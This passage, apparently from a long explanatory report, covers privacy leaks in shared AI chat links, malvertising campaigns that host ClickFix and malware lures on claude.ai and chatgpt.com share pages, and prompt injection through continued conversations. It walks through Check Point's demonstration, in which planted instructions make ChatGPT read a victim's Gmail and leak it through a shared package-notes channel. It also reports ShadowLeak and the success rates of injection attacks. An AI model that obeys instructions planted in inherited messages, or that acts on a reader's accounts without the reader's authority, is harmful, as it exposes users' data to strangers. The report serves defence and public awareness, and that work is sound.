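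The rate varied widely between assistants. The model flagged 7 percent of the ChatGPT conversations, 10 percent of those from Gemini and 37 percent of those from Copilot. Only 2,571 chats came from Copilot, and the links may have reached the archives by different routes, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Copilot's users are more careless.

To check the model, three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations. The model caught 69 of the 100 that the experts judged to contain private details, and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. These error rates can't hold for the full collection. If the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of all harmless chats, it would have flagged about 14,000 conversations even if none of them contained anything private, but it flagged only 8,131. The 200 chats must have been harder to judge than the rest. The true share could therefore be somewhat above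 or below 8 percent, and the check isn't enough to estimate the difference.

Comparing the model's results with the experts' on the 200 chats casts doubt on the ranking. The model reported location about twice as often as the experts did because it flagged passing references to cities. It reported profile details much less often than they did, missing many job titles and employers. These errors may be much of the reason location ranks first. The model and the experts nearly agreed on health.

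The count also excludes uploaded files and the assistants' replies. The experts found CVs and medical prescriptions among the files users had attached, and some replies revealed private facts that the assistant had retained from earlier conversations. A person could therefore reread every message they typed, find nothing private, and still share something they had told the assistant months before.

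Long chats were riskier. About 2 percent of the conversations were so long that the software had to split them, and 20 percent of these contained a private disclosure. Of the disclosures in these long chats, 60 percent came in the last quarter of the conversation, so someone who checks only the first screen before pressing Share will miss most of them. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may relax as a chat goes on, but they acknowledge that a complicated problem may simply need more detail by the end.

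### Chats that people let researchers record

Some studies use chats that people never shared by link. The best-known collection, WildChat, comes from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let researchers record and publish the conversations, as *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) explains. WildChat's creators used software to remove names and email addresses. Other researchers later found sensitive details that the software had missed, and the creators removed more, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

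Donation requires more of participants. For the dataset behind *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), paid volunteers used their right under European data protection law to request their own ChatGPT histories. They then gave these to the researchers, knowing what they were sharing and with whom.

Studies of chat logs tend to report much higher rates of disclosure. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to check 1,242,109 user messages and found personal information in 34.5 percent of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations and found personal health information in 21.3 percent. Of those, 632 included identifiers such as a patient number.

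The health figure is about 65 times the rate in *Chatbot Confessions*, which found 327 health disclosures in about 100,000 shared chats. Part of the gap must come from different definitions, since the higher figure includes people who mention their age in a question about exercise. But part of it is probably real, because people who have just described their symptoms have good reason not to share the chat.

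People choose which conversations to share, and *ShareChat* suggests that they pick ones they consider appropriate or valuable. An automated filter flagged 2.9 percent of users' messages in the *ShareChat* collection as toxic, compared with 6.05 percent in WildChat. The *sharetrawl* maintainers add that people share what is funny or outrageous, which could have the opposite effect. WildChat is also skewed, because free and anonymous access attracts people who want to try things they wouldn't do under their own names.

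A second selection happens after sharing, because a chat enters these collections only if its link appears somewhere the collectors look. Grok supplied 10 percent of *ShareChat* and 33 percent of *sharetrawl*, but neither figure measures Grok's share of all shared chats or of all AI chats.

### Identifying someone without a name

This invented message, set in a fictional town, contains no name: "I work at the supermarket in Marlow Bay, and in March I was diagnosed with myasthenia gravis. I've fallen twice in the stockroom and haven't told my manager. Can they dismiss me?"

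Suppose the supermarket belongs to a chain with 100,000 employees, of whom 150 work in this town of 30,000 people, and suppose that one person in 5,000 has the illness. The employer and the illness together fit about 20 people across the country. The town and the illness fit about six. The employer and the town fit 150. But if all three apply, the expected number of *other* people who match is

149 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.03,

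so there is about a 97 percent chance that the author is the only one. This assumes that the illness is no more common among the shop's staff than elsewhere, and that the message is true.

A reader still needs some other information to connect the description to a name. A colleague who already knows about the diagnosis can make that connection, and learns about the falls. A stranger might find the link in a fundraising page or a post in a patients' group.

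Software that looks for names, phone numbers and email addresses would find none in this message. Mollaeefar and colleagues give the example of a city, a rare disease and an employer, which can identify someone when combined, and argue that conventional redaction tools cannot judge when such a combination becomes too specific. Users seem to reveal most personal information through context like this. They stated their age outright in 1.5 percent of the 1.24 million messages and their gender in 0.3 percent.

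A language model can do this kind of reading in bulk. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that at least one of six sensitive attributes could be correctly inferred from 239 of 240 conversations, and all six from 108. All the conversations were about mental health, so an average shared chat would reveal much less.

The consequences can be worse than embarrassment. In one archived chat that Digital Digging found, the user asked for a story mocking Egypt's president. The reporters judged that details in the conversation could identify the user.

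### Whether a public link permits reuse

Companies have full records of how people use their assistants, but outside researchers see little of this data. Public transcripts fill some of that gap by showing how people use real products, including citations and other features, outside a study. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* argue that older datasets lag six to twelve months behind current use and often remove harmful output, so researchers have few real conversations on which to test safety monitors. The measurements in *Chatbot Confessions* also depended on reading chats that users had never offered for research.

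*ShareChat* points out that users created the links voluntarily and that the collection didn't involve private accounts or bypassing a login. That is a good defense against a charge of unauthorized access, but it doesn't establish that anyone agreed to be in a dataset. Ana shared her link so her brother could read an answer about a lease, and the landlord she described at length hadn't agreed to any sharing.

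Mollaeefar and colleagues felt this difficulty about their own study. They took the public anger of August 2025 to mean that many users had not understood how visible a shared chat was, so they treated the chats as confidential, read only the 200 they needed for the check, and published totals. They acknowledge that this prevents anyone else from verifying the results. For example, another team would need the same chats to resolve the puzzle about their error rates.

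The case for reusing a chat is strongest when its author posted the link publicly, and weakest when a scanner or archive picked it up from a private message. *sharetrawl* records where it found the links to many of its chats, so its maintainers could treat these cases differently. They could also check whether each link still works and drop chats that their authors have deleted, since deletion is the clearest objection most people will make. They currently remove a chat from the current and earlier versions of the dataset when someone in it asks, but that person must first know the dataset exists.

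## Judging a shared page on a trusted AI site

Ana's brother found her chat useful, so he decides to install an AI assistant on his Mac. He searches for Claude's desktop app and clicks the first result, a paid advertisement, which opens a page on claude.ai. He checks the address, as people have told him to for years, and it is genuine. The page is labeled Apple Support and gives him a line of text to paste into his computer, but pasting it would give a stranger his saved passwords.

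People who searched for Claude in May 2026 landed on pages like this. The attackers had opened an account, made a chat and pressed Share, without breaking into Anthropic's systems.

### What a genuine address proves

Before a browser shows a page, it checks the site's certificate, a digital credential that ties a server to a domain such as claude.ai. This protects people from servers that impersonate Anthropic's. But the certificate covers the whole domain, and any user can add a page to that domain by sharing a chat. A genuine address therefore proves that Anthropic's servers sent the page, but not who wrote it.

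Other services that host their users' files have had the same problem. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) lists malicious documents in Dropbox, phishing in Google Docs and malware in comments on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Visitors to Dropbox expect a file that somebody uploaded, but visitors to chatgpt.com expect ChatGPT's answers or a notice from OpenAI, and an attacker's text in the familiar layout can pass for either.

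Security filters often go by the domain too. They look it up in a database of known sites, block the link if the site has a bad record, and otherwise let it through. The domains chatgpt.com and claude.ai deserve their good records, since nearly everything on them is harmless. Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, a report for the browser-security company Push Security, points out that the filters classify the domain correctly. An employer could block the whole site, but its staff would then lose access to the assistant. A filter can also block a single share page by its full address, but somebody has to find and report the page first, and by then the attacker may have made another.

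The part of the address after the domain is more informative. In a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation, "share" comes right after the domain, so a reader who knows the format can tell that a user made the page. The advertisement Kaspersky examined did not display the full address, though, so anyone deciding whether to click saw only that it led to chatgpt.com.

### From an advertisement to stolen passwords

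The campaigns mostly follow one sequence. An attacker uses an assistant's features to put a page on the assistant's site, then buys a search advertisement that leads there. A person who searches for the product, or for help with a computer problem, sees the advertisement above the ordinary results and clicks it. The page either tells the reader to run a command or offers a download. Both lead to malware, usually an infostealer, which copies passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker. Because cookies keep a browser logged in, a thief who has one may not need the password.

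In a ClickFix attack, the attacker persuades people to run a malicious command themselves. On a Mac, they paste it into Terminal, a program that runs typed commands. A single line can download a program from a remote server and start it. Attackers often hide the server's address by encoding part of the line so that it looks like random letters and numbers.

Apple's Gatekeeper checks applications that people download, but a command pasted into Terminal bypasses that check, according to *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, a report by Huntress, which monitors its customers' computers for intrusions.

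Security companies differ on who falls for ClickFix. Maharaj blames AI tools for making it normal to install software by command among people who can't tell a safe command from a harmful one. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* argues that the attackers were targeting technically skilled people, who run commands all day and so don't hesitate to run another. Neither company has published figures on how technically experienced the victims were. Both explanations could be true, and programmers have no reason to feel safe.

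In four out of five ClickFix attacks that Push Security sees, the victim arrives from a search engine, so caution about links in emails and other messages doesn't help much.

### ChatGPT and Grok, December 2025

On December 5, 2025, Huntress investigated an alert from a customer's Mac and found no phishing email or infected installer. The user had searched Google for how to free up disk space. Two results near the top led to AI chats, one on ChatGPT's site and one on Grok's. The user opened the ChatGPT page, read numbered steps described as not touching personal data, and ran the command they included.

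The command installed AMOS, a Mac infostealer that criminals rent to one another. It prompted the user for their password, checked that it was correct and used it to take full control of the machine. This version also looked for two cryptocurrency wallet apps and, if it found them, replaced them with copies that prompt for the wallet's recovery phrase. If the user shut the malware down, it restarted within a second.

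AMOS was already common. Sophos, another security company, reports that AMOS accounted for almost 40 percent of its macOS protection updates in 2025. That figure reflects how often Sophos had to adjust its defenses, not how many Macs AMOS infected.

Kaspersky (2025) reported a second campaign on December 15. An advertisement targeting people looking for Atlas, OpenAI's browser, led to a ChatGPT share page with a short installation guide. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide and then removed the rest of the conversation. The guide's command also installed AMOS, along with a backdoor that let the attackers control the Mac later.

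Both campaigns put the false instructions in a real AI chat, whereas earlier attackers would have needed a fake website. Huntress first wrote that its case was not ClickFix, because the user had not seen a fake human-verification test, but Kaspersky classified its own case as a ClickFix variant. Both cases fit the term if it describes what the victim does.

A good clue on the Atlas page was the line ChatGPT displayed above the chat, "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". OpenAI would have no reason to publish its installation guide as an anonymous user's chat. The disk-space page was harder to judge because a chat is a natural place for such advice. The best clue there was the command, which contained an encoded web address. Deleting files from a Mac does not require a program from an unknown server. The password request also did not look like a normal macOS window,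 but the command was already running by then.

Accounts differ on how the disk-space chats reached the top of Google. Huntress attributes their position to SEO poisoning, the manipulation of search rankings. But Huntress analyst Jonathan Semon told IT Brew, in *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help*, that the customer had clicked a sponsored result. An advertisement would explain how a ChatGPT page appeared there despite the noindex rule OpenAI had added that summer, since advertisers pay for separate space above the ordinary results.

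### Claude, May and June 2026

Attackers had already used a Claude artifact to spread MacSync, another infostealer for Macs, in a campaign described by the security company Anvilogic. In May 2026 they turned to shared Claude chats.

Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at the Trendyol Group, reported one such chat on May 10. The news site BleepingComputer found another the same day, according to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026). In both cases, a Google ad led to a real share page with false instructions for installing Claude on a Mac. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, issued an alert on May 12, *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026).

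ChatGPT's Atlas page showed its author as anonymous, but these Claude pages appeared to come from "Apple Support". Claude's share pages show the name on the author's account. Moonlock, which makes Mac security software, opened a Claude account with only an email address and had no trouble naming it "Apple Support". Showing the account name lets an attacker pose as a company, and it also exposes honest users, as the archived chats did.

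The name was also a warning sign, because Apple has its own support website and little reason to publish instructions for Anthropic's product as a chat on Anthropic's site.

macOS Tahoe 26.4 and later warn users about possible ClickFix attacks, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026). The user in Huntress's December case saw no security warning.

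Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a victim who searched for Claude on a Mac, clicked a sponsored result and ran the command in the supposed Apple guide. MacSync took browser cookies, passwords, Telegram sessions and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers and cloud accounts. On a work computer, such keys could also give a thief access to the employer's systems.

The advertisements continued into June. Zscaler, a network-security company, found that the people behind MacSync had switched from spreading it through pirated applications to using ClickFix. According to Cyber Security News, Zscaler found 22 Google advertising campaigns behind the activity from June 12 to 19.

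### What Trend Micro counted

Trend Micro followed one operation from April 8 to June 14, 2026, and divided it into six waves. At first the advertisements led to pages hosted on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service, under names that imitated Claude, ChatGPT Codex, Perplexity and several programming tools. Some were disguised as help pages for Macs that had run out of space. On May 6 the attackers began sending people to shared chats on claude.ai instead.

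| Dates in 2026 | Traffic hits | Hits on claude.ai share pages | Hits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8–13 | 753 | 0 | 126 |
| April 14–21 | 246 | 0 | 31 |
| April 22–28 | 652 | 0 | 93 |
| April 29–May 5 | 248 | 0 | 35 |
| May 6–14 | 294 | 289 | 33 |
| May 21–June 14 | 337 | 337 | 13 |

The six waves add up to 2,530 hits. Of these, 289 + 337 = 626 went to claude.ai, and

626 ÷ 2,530 ≈ 0.247,

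or about 25 percent. In the last wave all of them did.

A hit is a visit to a page, not an infection. One person can produce several hits, and many visitors presumably closed the page without running anything. Trend Micro sometimes calls these visitors victims, but it doesn't say how many ran the command. It also doesn't explain how it collected the counts, so readers can't tell what portion of the traffic it could see.

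In Trend Micro's data, the daily number of visitors was about the same just after the attackers moved to claude.ai as just before, and then fell by more than half, although Trend Micro describes the move as a major escalation. The attackers may have spent less on advertisements, or Google may have stopped more of them. The real address may still have made visitors more willing to follow the instructions or kept the pages online longer, but hit counts don't measure either effect.

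The attackers depended little on any one page. Trend Micro found at least 45 share pages in the fifth wave and 61 in the last. The average was about six hits per page, so removing a typical page would have lost the attackers only a few visitors. The busiest page Trend Micro identified had 55 hits.

About 30 percent of the hits came from Taiwan, and roughly two thirds from the Asia-Pacific region. Trend Micro thinks the attackers probably chose where their advertisements would appear. Maharaj's team found similar advertisements hard to reproduce and suspects that the attackers limited them by place or time. If Ana's brother asks a friend to repeat his search, the friend may not see the advertisement.

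Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks and benefit when a threat sounds large and new. Moonlock's article includes a free-trial offer, and Trend Micro's claim that "every traditional defensive signal collapses" appears above a list of its products. But several companies found these pages independently, BleepingComputer confirmed one itself, and Anthropic took action against the accounts responsible. This is enough to conclude that the attacks happened and stole data. Their scale is much less certain, because each company reports mainly on its own customers.

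### A false outage notice, May 2026

On May 29, 2026, Push Security described a page on chatgpt.com that did not look like a chat. ChatGPT can display web code that a user has made with it, and an attacker had used this feature to build a fake notice that the website was temporarily overloaded. The notice offered a desktop app as an alternative, and its button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, which supplied malware.

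Maharaj named the technique LLMShare, after large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Readers no longer had to paste a strange command, the obvious weakness of the earlier pages, but only to download an app from what seemed to be its maker. The technique also reached a wider group, many of whom had searched for "chatgpt" or a misspelling of it, probably to use the chatbot rather than install anything.

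The page didn't carry the December notice about a copied conversation, because it contained no conversation. Two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", showed that the outage notice was fake. They belonged to ChatGPT's tool for displaying user-made content and would not appear on a real outage notice. Pressing "Show code" revealed the code behind the false notice. But someone new to ChatGPT might not know what the buttons were for and could easily take them for part of the site.

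The download page's address was an easier clue, because it was not on chatgpt.com. Checking the address helps at this stage if the reader checks again after every click.

Automated checks fared worse. When Maharaj's team sent the download page's address to a scanning service, the site showed the scanner a harmless page about a virtual-reality company, but it showed the false download page to people using an ordinary browser. A clean scan result therefore doesn't prove that a page is safe for visitors.

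The false overload message appeared again months later on another shared ChatGPT link, described in ThreatCluster's *Malicious Use of ChatGPT Links to Distribute NetSupport RAT* (2026), first posted on September 1. This time it led Windows users through ClickFix steps to install NetSupport, a remote-access tool. Such tools have legitimate uses, but an attacker can use them to control the victim's computer.

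### A Claude artifact, July 2026

In July an attacker copied the download page for Claude's desktop app as an artifact and published it on claude.ai. A sponsored Bing result sent people searching for the app to the fake page. The campaign compromised at least 29 organizations on July 21 and 22, according to IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026), which relays Huntress's findings. The artifact had more than 7,100 views by the time Anthropic removed it.

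Dividing 29 by 7,100 (about 0.4 percent) does not give an infection rate. The views include repeat visits and probably some by researchers, one organization can have several infected computers, and Huntress can count only the victims it knows about.

The campaign's page looked as polished as the false outage notice but had a more believable purpose. People who searched for a download found what looked like a download page on the right company's domain, and they didn't have to paste a command. The file contained a genuine, digitally signed program from the software company JetBrains, along with a library, a file of code that the program loads when it starts, which the attackers had tampered with. The program loaded the library without checking it, which led to SectopRAT, malware that steals passwords, payment-card details and files from Windows computers.

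Anthropic puts the warning "Content is user-generated and unverified" on every artifact, which TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* describes as a response to earlier abuse. The warning appeared in small type in the top left corner, and Notebookcheck's *Fake Claude app* calls it the only clue on the page. Nobody knows how many visitors read it and left, but it clearly did not stop everyone, which is unsurprising because the rest of the page looked like an official download.

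The download button's address was a second clue, though the attackers had disguised it. It began with "claude.ai", followed by a domain that the attackers had registered. The end of a domain name shows who controls the site. For example, claude.ai.example.com belongs to whoever controls example.com, and they can put any words in front of it.

### A custom GPT, September 2026

In the next campaign, attackers made a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6", a name that sounds like one of OpenAI's models. Some people reached it through a sponsored Google result for ChatGPT. The page was on chatgpt.com, and victims could type messages as in any other chat, but the GPT gave practically the same reply to every message. The reply claimed that ChatGPT was having availability problems and linked to a supposed backup site.

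The link opened a fake Cloudflare security check hosted on Google Sites, a free website builder. To pass the check, visitors had to paste a command into Windows. The command started an installation that abused a genuine program signed by Canon, much as the July attackers had used one from JetBrains. The installation delivered a remote-access trojan that could record from the victim's camera and microphone, according to Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*.

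Someone reading a shared chat may wonder who the original user was. With a custom GPT, the reader asks the questions, so the answers seem to come straight from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI's model is generating them under instructions written by whoever configured the GPT.

Visitors could have noticed the odd behavior, since a working chatbot would not answer questions about dinner and taxes with the same message. OpenAI also has no need to host a backup of ChatGPT on Google Sites. The false security check was the strongest warning, because Huntress notes that no legitimate website makes visitors run a command to prove they are human.

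Palmer writes that there were at least 40 infections related to this campaign. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing* (Keverenge, 2026) reports more exactly that Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected to the Google Sites page, but could confirm the custom GPT as the starting point in only two. Others may have started there without leaving a record, or the attackers may have had other ways to bring people to the page.

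### What the companies did, and what still worked

After the December attacks, Google suspended the advertising accounts involved. Semon had also sent his findings to OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI did not respond to IT Brew's request for comment, and xAI replied only, "Legacy Media Lies."

Google's suspensions did not stop attackers from advertising shared chats. In the last wave alone, Trend Micro found 33 new Google advertising campaigns that led to shared Claude chats. Attackers can open more accounts or take over someone else's. Verification may identify an account's owner, but it can't guarantee that the owner is the one using the account or that the advertised page is safe. For example, 404 Media reported on a malicious advertisement for people seeking Claude plugins, which led to an outside website and not a shared chat. Google had verified the advertiser's legal name and location, and it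 removed the advertisement and suspended the account only after a complaint.

Anthropic acted on some malicious pages faster than others. The artifact was offline by the second day of the July campaign, after Huntress reported it. The malicious chats that Moonlock examined in May were still online when it published its article, five days after Albayrak's report, though the advertisements for them seemed to be gone. When Trend Micro reported its findings, Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the chats and said it was adding further protections against abuse of shared chats.

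Removing a page from claude.ai does not affect the attacker's servers. Through August, Huntress continued to see infections involving the outside site that the July artifact used. Other pages or old links could still send people to that site.

OpenAI took down the "Plus 5.6" GPT by September 25, but two days later researchers found another from the same campaign. A variant of the December attack was still in use in August 2026, when Cato Networks reported sponsored results for a fake download of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The attack again delivered AMOS.

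In these cases, companies seem to have taken pages down only after someone outside reported them. They may have caught other pages on their own and never mentioned them, so this doesn't show that their automatic checks fail. But a reader can't assume that a page is safe just because it is still online.

### What a reader can rely on

It is worth looking for signs that a user made the page, but finding none is very weak evidence that a user didn't. The signs differ among ChatGPT chats, code displayed in ChatGPT, Claude artifacts and custom GPTs, and companies can change them at any time, so few people will keep track of them all.

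The instructions on a shared page are a better guide to its safety than its domain. Every campaign here needed the reader to run a command or install a program. Ana's chat about her lease calls for neither, so her brother can read it without this particular risk. If a shared page does tell him to do something to his computer, a trusted domain no longer helps him judge it, and he should look for the same instruction somewhere that only the software's maker can publish.

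For a download, that means typing the maker's address or using a saved bookmark, and ignoring advertisements. Notebookcheck notes that Anthropic offers its apps on claude.com, while the pages in these attacks were on claude.ai. Ana's brother could therefore have confirmed that the domain belonged to Anthropic and still been in the wrong place for a download.

Advice about fixing a computer is harder to judge, because real guides also contain commands and there may be no official version to compare. Kaspersky suggests asking an AI chatbot what the command does and whether it is dangerous. When its researchers tried this with the false Atlas instructions, ChatGPT advised against following them. The question should be asked in a new chat, not in a continuation of the attacker's. Even a reassuring answer doesn't prove the command is safe, because many of these commands only fetch a file from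 a server. The assistant may not have seen that file, and the server's owner can replace it at any time.

If Ana's brother still can't find out what a command does, he should not run it, even if his disk stays full for another day. Anyone who has already run such a command should assume that someone has stolen the passwords saved on that computer.

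## Continuing a conversation that someone else wrote

A member of the tenants' forum sends Ana's brother a link to another shared ChatGPT conversation, about getting a deposit back from a landlord. It contains no commands and no downloads. He reads it, finds it sensible and, using a ChatGPT account connected to his Gmail, types a question underneath about how long a landlord has to return the money.

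When someone continues a conversation that an attacker wrote, the attacker tries to manipulate that person's assistant, and an ordinary question can be enough to start the attack. In the malware campaigns, the attacker had to persuade a person to run or install something.

### Reading and replying

The model plays no part until Ana's brother replies, when ChatGPT copies the conversation into his account.

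Microsoft's Copilot works in much the same way. According to Microsoft, viewing a shared conversation adds nothing to the reader's history, and the reader's first message creates the copy. *Can I continue a conversation that was shared with me?*, from the French company Mistral AI, explains that the page stays read-only until the reader clicks Continue. This extra step makes it clearer that the reader is taking over the chat, though someone who already has a question in mind will probably click without much thought.

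Once a reader replies in a shared conversation, the model works from a stranger's text with the reader's permissions. Microsoft tells people who share a Copilot chat that the link gives nobody access to their files or email, because access depends on the permissions of whoever is signed in. That rule is less reassuring for the reader, because the stranger's text has reached an assistant that can open the reader's files and email.

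The stranger's words can also reach a model without Ana's brother replying to them. This happens if he opens the page in a browser with a built-in assistant, such as OpenAI's Atlas, and asks the assistant to summarise it. The browser company Brave has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to instructions planted in the material they read (Fortune, 2025).

### Check Point's demonstration

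*The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev of the security company Check Point, showed how much such an attack could do (dated September 8, 2026, in Check Point Research's publication list, *AI Research*). An attacker could plant an instruction in a prompt for the victim to paste, in a shared conversation, or in the configuration of a custom GPT. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), a single ordinary message from the victim then led ChatGPT to answer the question and also carry out a hidden task.

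The stolen data left through an internal store of software packages, a part of ChatGPT that users never see. ChatGPT runs code, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, in a container, a computing environment that OpenAI seals off from the internet and from other users' containers. Code often depends on ready-made packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from the store. The containers could also attach small notes to the packages, and a container working for one account could read notes left by a container working for another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point comparing these notes to a clipboard that the two accounts shared.

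In outline, the attack ran like this:

1. The attacker left a command in the notes.
2. The victim, whose chat already contained the planted instruction, sent an ordinary message.
3. ChatGPT followed the instruction, looked in the notes and found the command.
4. It read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result in the notes, while also answering the victim's question.
5. The attacker's own ChatGPT session picked up the result.

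The attacker needed neither the victim's password nor a server to receive the data. The victim got a normal answer. According to Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, the only trace was the activity label "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late for the victim to refuse.

The command was in the notes, so the planted instruction only had to direct ChatGPT to them. Someone who read a prepared chat carefully before replying might therefore have found no mention of email. Divya calls the instructions hidden but does not explain whether a person scrolling through the shared page could have seen them. This matters for anyone who relies on reading a chat before continuing it, and long chats are hard to check even when nobody has hidden anything.

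The data an attacker could take depended on what the victim's session could reach. Gmail was the example, but a session might also have access to Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files or earlier chats. A person with no connected apps had less data at risk, but an attacker could still take what they typed into the conversation.

### What the demonstration establishes

Check Point carried out the attack itself as a test, and the press accounts report no case of criminals using it. TechRadar tells readers that they will probably never be exposed in this way through ChatGPT, although its headline about a bug that "let strangers read Gmail messages" suggests that real attacks took place.

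The press accounts give no success rate and do not name the model version. A single success shows that the attack was possible, but not whether it works every second time or once in a thousand attempts, which would determine whether criminals bothered with it. The accounts also leave unclear whether the Gmail test began with a shared conversation or with one of the other two carriers. Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may have the same design weakness. This is plausible, since many of them run code and rely on shared internal services, but the accounts report no tests on them.

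OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal store that Check Point used to get data out, and the method no longer worked by the time Check Point published its findings. The fix did not change what happens when someone replies to a shared chat, so a stranger's text can still become part of the reader's conversation.

Researchers have kept finding other ways to extract data. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, in which nearly invisible text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send details from the victim's inbox to an attacker's server without the victim clicking anything. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

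Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path from ChatGPT's supposedly sealed containers to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could use it to leak a user's messages and uploaded files without triggering a warning or asking for confirmation. OpenAI closed the path on February 20, 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News (2026). Lockdown Mode, an advanced security setting in ChatGPT, also had a flaw that could expose whole conversations until OpenAI fixed it on September 18, according to 송's *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* (2026).

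These repairs are useful because each one forces an attacker to find another way to get data out. But an assistant with permission to send email already has a way to do that, and nobody would call it a flaw. Some attacks don't need to get data out at all. A planted instruction might steer the answer about the deposit towards a claims company that the stranger owns, much as the landlord's listing did in OpenAI's apartment example. Ana's brother would then lose money even though none of his data had leaked.

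### Whose instructions are they?

Developers train assistants to put the company's rules before the user's requests, and the user's requests before anything written in a web page or an email. OpenAI's definitions of prompt injection follow this order, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In an indirect injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the model receives through a tool, such as a web page it has opened.

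An inherited conversation doesn't fit either definition well. A stranger wrote it, as in an indirect injection, but the text arrives as earlier messages in the chat rather than through a tool. If ChatGPT presents those messages to the model exactly as it presents the reader's own, a request in them to read Gmail wouldn't need to override any instruction, because users may ask ChatGPT to read their Gmail. A model that followed its order of priority perfectly could therefore still do what the stranger wanted.

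OpenAI's help pages on sharing don't explain whether ChatGPT tells the model that someone else wrote the copied messages. It may already do so. The demonstration doesn't settle the question either, because it includes no success rate or account of what the model received.

There is a good case for trusting inherited messages less. Ana's brother did not write them and may only have skimmed them, and their author never had any right to direct his accounts. The problem can arise without bad intentions. Suppose Ana, in her chat about the lease, had reasonably asked ChatGPT to search her own Gmail for the landlord's letters. When her brother continues the chat, her request is in a conversation connected to his mailbox, although he never asked for a search.

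The objection is that people continue a chat because they want what is in it. Ana may have told ChatGPT which country she lives in, when the lease began and that she prefers short answers. If the assistant ignored all that, her brother might as well start a new chat. Some people also share a chat with themselves to move it from one account to another, so all the inherited messages are their own.

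This objection is weaker than it looks because an assistant can use a message as information without treating it as permission. It can rely on the date of Ana's lease, and even keep its answers short, but still not open anyone's email just because she once asked it to. People who move their own chats between accounts would occasionally have to repeat a request, but that seems a minor inconvenience compared with letting any author of a shared chat act as the reader.

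The assistant's earlier answers need the same caution, although they are easy to overlook. A stranger's prompts shaped them, so they can contain a false statement or an apparent agreement to do something later. The model may then continue as if that agreement were settled. ThaiCERT reports a related result from September 2025, when the security company SPLX showed that manipulated conversation context could influence what a ChatGPT agent did.

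Marking the copied messages as another person's would help the model tell them from the reader's. The service has the information to do this because its software makes the copy, but it would have to distinguish more than two writers. If Ana's brother continues the deposit chat and shares the result with Ana, and she continues it too, her copy contains messages by three people. Marking everything before her first message as her brother's would hide the fact that a stranger wrote some of it.

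A mark is also only more text in the model's input, and without an enforced boundary between instructions and other material, a clever enough passage may change what the model does despite the mark. Ordinary software around the model can be stricter. When a conversation began with someone else's messages, the software could hold back each request to a connected app until the reader approves it, however persuasive the messages are.

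### How well current models resist

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, indirect injections succeeded far more often than direct ones. In figures updated on August 3, 2026, direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time, or one in 2,000. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. Indirect attacks succeeded an average of 3.77 percent of the time against Sol (roughly one in 27), 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna.

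The two sets of tests used different attacks, so the ratio of their rates does not measure how much harder indirect attacks are to stop. TechRepublic also cautions that the percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the chance that a real user's data will leak.

Suppose, only to make the sum concrete, that 1,000 people replied to a planted chat and that Sol's indirect rate applied to it. The expected number of successful attacks would be

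1,000 × 0.0377 ≈ 38.

The actual number could be very different, because all 1,000 people would have received the same text. The attack might work on no one or on nearly everyone, depending on whether the model reliably recognised or reliably missed it. An average over many different attacks doesn't show this variation. An attacker can also test a chat privately before sharing it.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at very different rates depending on where the model was working, according to results Anthropic published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 percent without the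 safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

The growth over repeated attempts is informative. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the probability of at least one success after *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.822^*n*,

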